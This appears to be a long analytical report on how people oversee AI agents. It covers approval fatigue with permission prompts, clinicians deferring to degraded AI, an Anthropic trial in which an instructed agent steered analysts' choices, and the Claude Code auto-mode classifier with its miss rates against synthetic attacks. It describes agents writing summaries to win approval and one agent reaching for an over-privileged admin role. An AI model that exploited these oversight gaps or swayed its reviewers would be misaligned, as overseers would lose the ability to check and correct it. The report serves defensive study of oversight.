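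The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Laboratory research on vigilance and rare targets would predict this decline. But the testers missed about 83 per cent even at the start, so most of the failure must have some cause other than tiredness within a session, such as weak incentives or habits they brought with them.

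Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell whether everyone catches about one in seven or whether a careful seventh of people catch nearly all of them and the rest catch none. In the second case, an employer could make the careful people its reviewers. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent also compares different testers, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when each tester saw the command. If impatient testers got through more prompts, part of the fall reflects differences between the testers.

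The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no database to lose, so they had less reason to check than an engineer at work, but people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It gave no figure from the trial for how many harmless commands the program blocked. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the missing figure is a reason for caution about the 89 per cent, though not a reason to think better of the 13.6 per cent.

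People can do much better than this in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on the actions one at a time blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. The figure rises to 68 per cent if we exclude a telephone call to the airport, which nearly all of them allowed and many people would probably welcome.

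More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation were bad, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Both probably helped participants catch the bad ones. From the low-prevalence effect alone, we would expect a higher catch rate than in a session where one prompt in dozens is bad. Yan's participants were also looking for something milder than danger, so the two catch rates don't measure the same skill.

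Yan's experiment also gives no support to the popular idea that people would check more carefully if they saw fewer prompts. One group saw only ten prompts because a model had already cleared eight of the harmless actions. This group approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Another group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask me" for 81 per cent of them. When the assistant did ask, they approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions. That figure is less comparable because Yan added some people to the group after the random assignment had ended, and its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent them. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone.

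Some attentive reviewers may have no way to tell that a command is dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval, but in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine however carefully the user reads it, and approving it authorises whatever the script contains. This explanation fits Anthropic's trial less well, because the danger of its planted commands was clear, at least to the people who chose them.

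### Physicians and an AI that got worse

A programmer may see permission prompts as an interruption to her work, but judging evidence is a physician's job. Medicine is therefore a harder test of the idea that people review carelessly mainly because they don't care about the check.

In November 2026, the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then zero. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. Only six of them (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5 per cent said so.

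The final score is better than it looks, because the AI was wrong in every case in the last block and physicians could be correct only by departing from its answer. They did this in more than half of the cases, yet most of them did not report that the system had deteriorated. It seems people can correct one answer after another without changing their opinion of the system that produces them. That is a serious weakness in an overseer, whose job includes reporting when the system is broken.

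Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is often proposed as a way to reduce overreliance. It did not improve performance, and in the last block this group scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display in that block, so an independent first view may have been of little use. The study had 48 participants, 38 per cent of them still in training, and is too small to show that cognitive forcing does harm. Real systems also rarely fail so abruptly, and a slower decline might be harder to notice.

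Radiologists have a related problem when an AI misses something. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covers an eye-tracking study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent. They also looked at these images less closely. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) adds that correct suggestions did not change how readers searched, and that readers coped well when the AI marked something harmless. Most of the harm came from the AI's failure to mark cancers, which readers seem to have taken as a sign that there was nothing to find.

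Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 per cent to 46. No hospital would accept an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, but such frequent errors should, if anything, have made the readers more suspicious.

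Some reviewers, however, are more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readings made after an AI's reading with those made after a person's. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8 per cent against 85.0, because it raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had set. If most of the AI's errors were false alarms, the result is consistent with the eye-tracking study, because a reader can examine and dismiss a mark the AI has made but has nothing to examine when it misses a cancer.

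### How people review AI-written code

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers also looked longer at code when it was labelled as AI-generated. The study tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones. The label increased the time participants spent looking at a passage by up to 60 per cent for more complex code, and they scanned it about as thoroughly as without the label. The researchers planted faults in the files to make them realistic but did not score whether participants found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped them find more faults.

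Records from working projects show that AI agents' code gets less scrutiny than people's in some respects. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can discuss before the project merges (accepts) it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merged 34.5 per cent of agents' pull requests with no human review, not much more than the 30.5 per cent for people's. But projects merged agents' requests several times faster and with less discussion per line, and only about a quarter of agents' requests involved any person besides the author. The share that people review has been rising.

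*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merge faster. But pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments than people's, which it takes as evidence that reviewers engage with them more actively. Comment counts have the same weakness as approval counts. In the projects that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers, agents wrote 72 per cent of the comments on agents' pull requests, and about a quarter of people's comments were instructions to an agent. Of the agents' pull requests that were reviewed, agents alone reviewed 58 per cent and people alone 8 per cent. Someone may also read a change carefully without leaving a comment.

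### Has attention moved to where it counts?

The engineer who no longer reads prompts could argue that she and others like her have replaced a wasteful check with better ones. She could say that she reads the plan before the agent starts, watches for signs of trouble while it works and reads the finished code. A minute spent on the plan can redirect an hour of work, whereas checking a command usually just confirms that it lists some files.

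The best evidence for her defence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on earlier Claude Code records. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

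The figures also fit a less flattering account. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* observes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and they let about 91 turns in 100 run without interruption. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before then.

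People who interrupt an agent are following its work, but mostly to get the result they want. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted most often to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Others interrupted because they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. Sixty-five per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

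Many programmers say they pay closer attention to riskier requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Most respondents (76.6 per cent) said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

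Wu and colleagues compared how the same developers review an agent's code and its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance. A developer who reviews the code instead of the actions can still fix a clumsy function, but if the agent deletes customer records or sends a password to an outside server, the finished code may contain no trace of it.

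Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom made up for it with other safeguards. Developers who granted more autonomy approved more actions without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and they did not reliably use more safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. Knowing about the danger did not seem to help either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. However, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely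 to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. The survey relies on volunteers' reports of their own behaviour.

The engineer's defence is about half right. People do seem to shift their attention to whether the agent is doing what they asked, and this probably improves the work. There is much less evidence that they stay alert for a rare action that would do serious harm.

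### Telling a lapse from a shift

An employer could plant faults of varying seriousness and track the catch rate at each level to find out whether its reviewers have shifted their attention to serious faults or stopped checking carefully. In either case they will miss more of the trivial faults, but they will also miss more of the serious ones only if they have stopped checking carefully.

Suppose a company plants 40 trivial faults, which would cost $10 each to repair, and 40 serious ones, which would cost $10,000 each. In the first month its reviewers catch 24 of each kind. By the third month they catch only 4 of the trivial faults. If they now catch 30 of the serious ones, they have shifted their attention to the serious faults. Their overall catch rate has dropped from 60 per cent to 43, but the losses they prevent have risen from about $240,000 to about $300,000. If they catch only 5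 of the serious faults, their reviewing has become less effective, and they prevent losses of only about $50,000. An overall catch rate can therefore mislead too, unless the company separates the faults by how much harm they would do.

The company also has to decide when a catch counts. A reversible fault should count as caught if the reviewer spots it at any point before the work goes live. She might approve a bad code change and notice it in the finished work an hour later, and a test that counted only her response to the prompt would be unfair to her. If the fault is irreversible, such as a command that wipes a database, it should count only if she stops it before it runs, because noticing it later is no use.

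Anthropic's trial covers one part of this test, a serious fault at the prompt. If users had been saving their attention for dangerous commands, they should have caught this one, but 86 per cent of the testers approved it. The trial could not measure whether they would have caught other errors later, in a plan or in the finished code, because Anthropic planted none there.

A company that ran the whole test would have to plant faults sparingly, because the low-prevalence effect means that a reviewer who meets one every morning will probably do better than she would in ordinary work. At one fault per reviewer per week, a team of ten would need eight weeks to review 80 faults.

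## Where reviewers meet the system they oversee

The engineer has only a few kinds of contact with the system behind her coding agent. She reads the agent's prompts and summaries, sometimes glances at a dashboard, and once joined a call with the developer's sales team. She never sees the training or the safety tests. Giddens called such contacts access points, and his account helps explain how a reviewer can deal with a system hundreds of times a week and still learn little about whether it is safe.

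### What happens at an access point

At an access point, faceless trust in a system combines with what Giddens calls a facework commitment, in which people meet in person and look for signs of each other's integrity. For example, a patient who trusts medicine in general meets a particular doctor.

Giddens thinks the doctor and the patient both know that her trust is really in medicine. But meeting the doctor also reminds her that fallible people practise it, so he has to reassure her about both himself and knowledge she cannot judge. He does much of this through his manner. Giddens also gives the examples of judges' gravity and cabin crew's cheerfulness. He thinks the crew's deliberate calm probably reassures passengers as much as any number of announcements about how safe flying is. He adds that calm matters most when people can see the danger.

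Experts also keep much of their work out of sight. Giddens calls this work backstage, as opposed to front stage, using terms from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Surgeons work backstage partly because they need special rooms and concentration. Giddens adds that experts make mistakes, and even good ones depend somewhat on luck, so they hide this from outsiders, who they presume will feel safer not seeing how often it happens. Patients would trust a hospital less if they knew about every error on its wards.

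This makes access points vulnerable. Outsiders have reason to be sceptical of expertise they can't judge, and a bad encounter seems to confirm their doubts. A householder whose heating engineers keep failing to fix the boiler may learn to repair it herself, and an investor who loses money on a stockbroker's tip may move what is left into a savings account. People who cannot leave a system may keep using it but become cynical. A good encounter can also build trust, because outsiders have little else to judge the system by.

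If the agent deletes a folder the engineer needed, she might stop using it and go back to typing commands herself. If her manager still expects her to work at the agent's pace, she is more likely to become cynical, and she can then approve prompts just as quickly as if she trusted the agent.

Giddens was writing about patients and passengers, whom nobody expects to inspect the surgeon or the pilot, but a reviewer's job is to inspect the system. A pilot's calm manner can help a nervous passenger through a flight, but an inspector can't learn anything about the engines from it, and she may stop checking them because she feels reassured.

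### Does trust start with the representative or the system?

Money, Luhmann's main example of system trust, needs no representative. Giddens agrees that some systems work this way, and he thinks people form much of their trust in expertise before they meet any expert. Schools teach science from first principles that seem beyond doubt, and only people who study it for years learn how much is still disputed. Most adults therefore come to a doctor with a general respect for technical knowledge, mixed with some suspicion. The visit can strengthen either. The trust researcher Frens Kroeger gives representatives a larger role in his article *Facework* (2017), which treats meetings with them as a way of creating trust in systems and organisations in the first place.

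The order matters for AI because trust that starts with the representative can spread to things the representative gives no evidence about. The engineer had used the agent for weeks before she knew anything about its developer. If the agent is polite and usually right, she may conclude that the company is careful and so its sandbox is secure. If she had first trusted the company for its reputation, she would probably forgive the agent a few clumsy commands, since her trust never depended on her own impression of it.

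An experiment could separate trust in the developer from trust in the agent. Researchers would give everyone the same agent but describe its developer differently to different groups, then keep the description fixed and vary how well the agent behaves. Comparing how much each change made people read the commands again would show whether they mainly trusted the developer or the agent. The answer may differ within an I.T. department between the manager who bought the agent after talking only to sales staff and the engineer who has only worked with the agent.

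### What reviewers see and who wrote it

AI oversight has at least six access points, and the reviewer sees something different at each.

| Access point | What the reviewer sees | What stays backstage | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The next command, sometimes with a short description | Its full effects, and the options the agent passed over | The agent; the developer designed the box and buttons |
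| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Alternatives it dropped, and steps it will improvise later | The agent |
| Summary of finished work | What the agent reports having done | Failed attempts, skipped checks and unstated choices | The agent |
| Dashboard | Counts, such as tasks finished or commands blocked | Errors nobody detected, and whatever nobody chose to count | Software, using measures that engineers chose |
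| Published safety report | Selected test results and the company's conclusions | Unpublished results and internal disagreements | The developer's staff |
| The company's staff | Answers, credentials and manner | Whatever they don't know or may not disclose | The staff, within limits their employer sets |

A permission prompt usually has the same box and buttons whether the agent is about to list some files or wipe a database, so a dangerous action looks like a routine one.

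A plan gives the reviewer more to check, because she can compare it with what she asked for, though not with the plans the agent might have written instead. Her approval also settles little about steps the agent hasn't thought of yet.

The summary is the access point least like Giddens's examples. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, imagines two agents that report, in the same words, that they resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. One agent had a good reason, because the older version referred to something the programmers had since removed. The other wrote whatever seemed least likely to prompt a question. A reviewer who sees only the report can't tell the two agents apart. Lumbroso calls language epistemic if it informs the reader in a way she can check, and cybernetic if it gets her to do something, such as approve. He worries about cybernetic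 text that looks epistemic.

In the first three rows, the agent under review is also its own representative. Doctors also describe their own work to patients, but other doctors can go backstage and inspect it. The reviewer is supposed to do the same for the agent, but for much of the day she reads the agent's own account of its work. Like Mitchell and colleagues, Lumbroso worries that agents may learn to win approval, and he expects the problem to grow where agents supervise other agents and a person reads only the last report in the chain.

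An agent can also fail to report a choice that it had no reason to hide. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked an AI analyst to estimate the effects of different features of a survey instrument. When told to use the programming language R, it reported effects for individuals on every run, but in Python it reported effects for the population as a whole. Neither choice was wrong, but each came from the language's most popular software library, not from the research question. A manager who read only the Python result couldn't tell that the choice of language had changed what the number meant. In another reanalysis, Nesta's own team had concluded that the data violated the method's core assumptions, but none of the agent's runs reached that conclusion.

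Someone decides what a dashboard counts, even though it looks more independent than a written account because software does the counting. If the number of blocked commands doubles, the agent may have become more dangerous, the filter may have improved, or people may be using the agent more.

Safety reports and staff bring the reviewer closer to the institution. In a safety report, a developer describes its tests and states how much risk it thinks remains. Outsiders sometimes assess these reports, though they may see little more of the developer's internal work than ordinary readers do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

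Meeting the staff is the only case that fully fits Giddens's idea of facework. A security manager can ask the developer's researcher an awkward question and see how she responds. Giddens noticed that insiders value such meetings too, which is why business people and academics travel to other continents to meet colleagues they could have telephoned. But the manager will learn more about the researcher than about the sandbox, and even an honest employee may describe a safeguard wrongly because she has never tested it herself.

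### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Some of the best evidence on how an agent's account affects an expert comes from a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), companies tend to assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment.

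Each analyst used Claude Code to study a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advice service. The board would extend the service to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, and otherwise close it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices the analysts faced. They could measure crops per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. They could compare how farms changed over time, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences. They also had to decide whether to cover all members or only those who had enrolled, and whether to give bigger farms more weight. Finally, they made a recommendation.

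A competent analyst could defend either option each time, but the choice could change the answer. If the advice raises crops per hectare by 5 per cent and operating costs per hectare by 3 per cent, the service easily clears the board's threshold when productivity is measured per hectare. Measured per dollar, the gain is only about 2 per cent, and the service fails. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a rather sensational Chinese report on the trial, notes that the board had not defined productivity.

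For each decision, the researchers flipped a coin to choose which option the agent would favour, then told the agent in hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account, adds that the instructions forbade the agent to falsify data and required it to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

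On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if they had ignored it. The same result would occur if the agent settled 72 per cent of the decisions and the analysts made the rest independently, matching its side half the time by chance. When the agent argued against a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor level of trust in AI reliably protected people.

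The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend extending the service when the agent favoured it, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.069). The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy their own estimate didn't support, though this 23-point difference could be chance too (p = 0.110). With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier steps. In an unplanned analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or close the service using only the coin flips for the four earlier decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

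Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, none of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent its position, and those who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

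The 15 per cent need not reflect the kind of denial found among estate agents. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued homes after seeing asking prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed them as much as they swayed students, but most of them, unlike the students, did not admit it. The analysts may have left out the AI agent because people who justify a statistical method give the statistical reason for it and rarely add who suggested it. A good argument is also no worse for having come from an AI agent. The trial doesn't show whether the analysts found the argument convincing or couldn't be bothered to look for another. In both cases, a manager who reads the justification will take it as much stronger evidence of independent judgement than it is.

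The agent also reduced serious flaws. IT之家 reports them in the method or code of 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it. The median analysis took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because only 11 people worked without the agent, and 新智元 says they chose to, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. Even so, six flawed analyses in 11 against three in 50 is a big gap, and an employer who banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might well get worse analyses.

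KIberblick lists several other limits. The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analytical work. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The biggest difference from ordinary use is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. But agents have leanings even without such instructions. When the researchers gave this agent none, it made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs.

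That consistency could mislead people who compare several studies. Five choices with two options each can combine in 32 ways, so ten analysts working independently would probably disagree somewhere, and readers would see from their disagreement how much the answer depends on judgement. If two analysts each accepted all five of an uninstructed agent's choices, their choices would match at least 83 per cent of the time (0.91 squared). Their agreement would look like confirmation, though it came from one source. IT之家 says the researchers worry about this false consensus particularly in AI safety research, where people may use a model to help judge whether models are safe.

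### Can software do facework?

Samsonov (2026) would object to much of this vocabulary. In *Assigning agency to AI means surrendering your own*, he argues that Claude is a software product, not a colleague, and that people forget this partly because it has a human name. Giddens's definition of facework raises a similar difficulty, because facework takes place between people who are physically present, and an agent has no face. It also can't be embarrassed or lose a licence to practise. Giddens thought professional codes, some backed by law, helped experts trust one another, but no similar code binds an agent.

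On a strict definition, then, an interface can't do facework. It can still produce the effect that Giddens cared about, in which the way someone presents knowledge leads an outsider to accept it even though she can't judge it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants saw only text. They answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answers. Some explained that they had deferred to the analysis because it seemed a reliable or expert source. They had some reason to defer, since average accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. But a reader who relies on the appearance of expertise can't tell when that appearance is misleading.

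Samsonov's point also implies that the facework is the developer's. A developer decides how its agent should sound, much as an airline trains cabin crew to stay cheerful. If the agent is a product, its assured tone is part of the product, and the company uses that tone to reassure the customer. When something goes wrong, a reviewer who thinks of the agent as a colleague may forgive it for an honest mistake, but she should be asking the developer why a summary of untested work sounded so sure.

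An agent can have this effect without deceiving anyone. 新智元 quotes the economist Alex Imas calling the trial's result a classic case of subconscious manipulation, which seems too strong because the agent gave its reasons openly. KIberblick reports, however, that the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and that in 39 per cent of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

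### Opening the backstage

The obvious remedy is to let reviewers see everything. Mitchell and colleagues complain that companies tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no way to do it. A raw log records each command and what the computer returned, and the returned output would give the engineer evidence that the agent did not write. Companies can also share such records with outsiders. After Claude models took real offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic released the transcript of one incident so that others could build on its analysis. Readers could check the company's account of that incident against the transcript, though the company still chose which transcript to release.

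Most people will not read many logs. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a study of Anthropic's staff in which agents spent more time waiting for people than working. Human attention was the bottleneck, and the study estimated how long a person would need just to read everything their agents produced. Logs are therefore most useful when a reviewer has a particular doubt and knows where to look.

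More explanation won't necessarily show a reviewer where to look. Lumbroso reviews three studies of what readers need. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues (2023) traced this to explanations that only scored how much each factor had counted, which gave readers nothing to check. They found that examples people could reason from did improve decisions. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to look up or could spot an inconsistency.

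Lumbroso proposes that an agent record, with every important choice, what would have changed it. His format has five parts: the options, the recommendation, the reason for it, the agent's confidence, and a condition that would overturn it. For the file conflict, the agent might write that it would have kept the older version if the program still used the part that the newer one leaves out. The engineer can search for that part in a few seconds. An agent could invent a condition, but she might discover that by checking, which she could not do with a bare assurance. Lumbroso would also have agents list what they did not verify. The support so far comes mainly from his own software projects, which had no comparison group and which he presents as illustrations.

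For judgement calls, the trial's researchers suggest that agents give the strongest case for each option. Turner thinks analysts can already get something like this by telling the agent, in its standing instructions file, to state its choices and explain why a competent person might choose differently. This instruction would have filled the gap in the trial. But it also doubles the reading, and an agent that favours one option may write a weak case for the other, so somebody should test the instruction before relying on it.

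The researchers also suggest asking for the reviewer's view before the agent gives its own. In 77 per cent of the trial's decisions the agent gave its view first, and they suspect the analyst often had no opinion yet. Going first may not help the reviewer much, since analysts who had already taken a side usually gave it up when the agent disagreed, and physicians in the heart-sound study did no better when they had to form their own view first. But if she writes down her first opinion and later changes her mind, a colleague can ask why.

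An employer could measure deference as the researchers did, by flipping a coin to decide which option the agent argues for. It would warn its analysts that the agent will sometimes argue for an assigned side, without saying when, and use only choices where either option is acceptable. By chance, an analyst's decisions would match the assigned side in about 50 of 100 cases. If they match in 60, the agent is settling about a fifth of the choices. If they match in 86, it is settling nearly three quarters, and the company should stop counting the analyst's signature as a second opinion.

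## When an automated check replaces the human one

An employer who finds that a reviewer approves almost everything can try to make her read more carefully or have a program do the check instead. Anthropic chose a program in 2026 for Claude Code, whose "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Unlike a team that gradually stops checking, Anthropic announced the change, explained it and published test results, so outsiders can challenge the decision.

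### What happens to a proposed action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the classifier reviews. Claude Code can read files without review because reading changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project folder because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. Narrow rules that the user has written, such as permission to run one particular test, still apply. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

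The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons step by step, which clears most of the false alarms. More than twenty built-in rules describe what to block, such as permanently destroying data, sending it outside the company or switching off logging. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. If she asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), she may have meant only the ones on her own computer, so the agent is not allowed to delete those on the shared server.

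The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but none of the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including them, along with the output of earlier commands, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far. A human reviewer mostly reads the agent's account of its own work, so in this respect the automated check is closer to verification than the human review it replaced.

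When the automated check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return, and the agent stops if nobody is there to answer them. Users can also list commands that must always produce a prompt, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. In one case inside Anthropic, the check blocked an agent that tried to use a role with full administrative control after someone had asked it to set up read-only access to billing.

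### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an opt-in research preview and recommended it for isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It stayed optional for Enterprise customers at first so that their administrators could review the change. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November, less than eight months after the preview began. Sessions launched by scripts or configured for US health data still started with manual prompts.

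Anyone can switch back to manual prompts with a keystroke, but as Vonk (2026) points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, a default also applies to people who never thought about it. Vonk says he had switched auto mode on himself by June, knew what it did, and accepted that if it went wrong "that was on me". In Luhmann's later terms, he trusted auto mode, because he knew the alternative and would have blamed himself if it failed. Someone who installed Claude Code in November may never have seen a manual prompt, so she is more likely to have confidence in auto mode than trust.

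### How much harm gets through

Anthropic compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026, using real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose customers had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. There was a gap at every level of severity.

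Unlike the paid testers in Anthropic's trial, these users were working on their own projects and had something to lose. The lower figure is more impressive than it looks, because auto mode lets an agent work longer without stopping and so gives it more chances to do damage in a session.

But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each were seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though neither mode was safer. Anthropic gives no sample sizes or flagging rates, so outsiders can't rule this out.

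Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic had warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful review of high-stakes systems. If people took that advice, the manual sessions included more work on live databases, where serious harm is easiest to cause. Many users also had rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic does not say how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions had appeared in one. The comparison is reasonable evidence that switching to auto mode did no great harm, though only weak evidence that it cut serious accidents by more than half.

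Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate fell to 7 per cent. That figure combines attacks Anthropic had seen with a set it had not. On the unseen set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12 per cent, it fell to just under 8, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks.

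The miss rate depends heavily on the test cases. Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

| Test | What the classifier had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what its staff had asked for | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
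| Anthropic's trial with paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research, before and after changes | Synthetic attacks in real coding work | 12%, then 7% |

The classifier did worst on the 52 real actions, which are the closest to what an engineer would meet at work. It missed nine of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user knows what she agreed to, so she would seldom make this mistake if she read the prompt.

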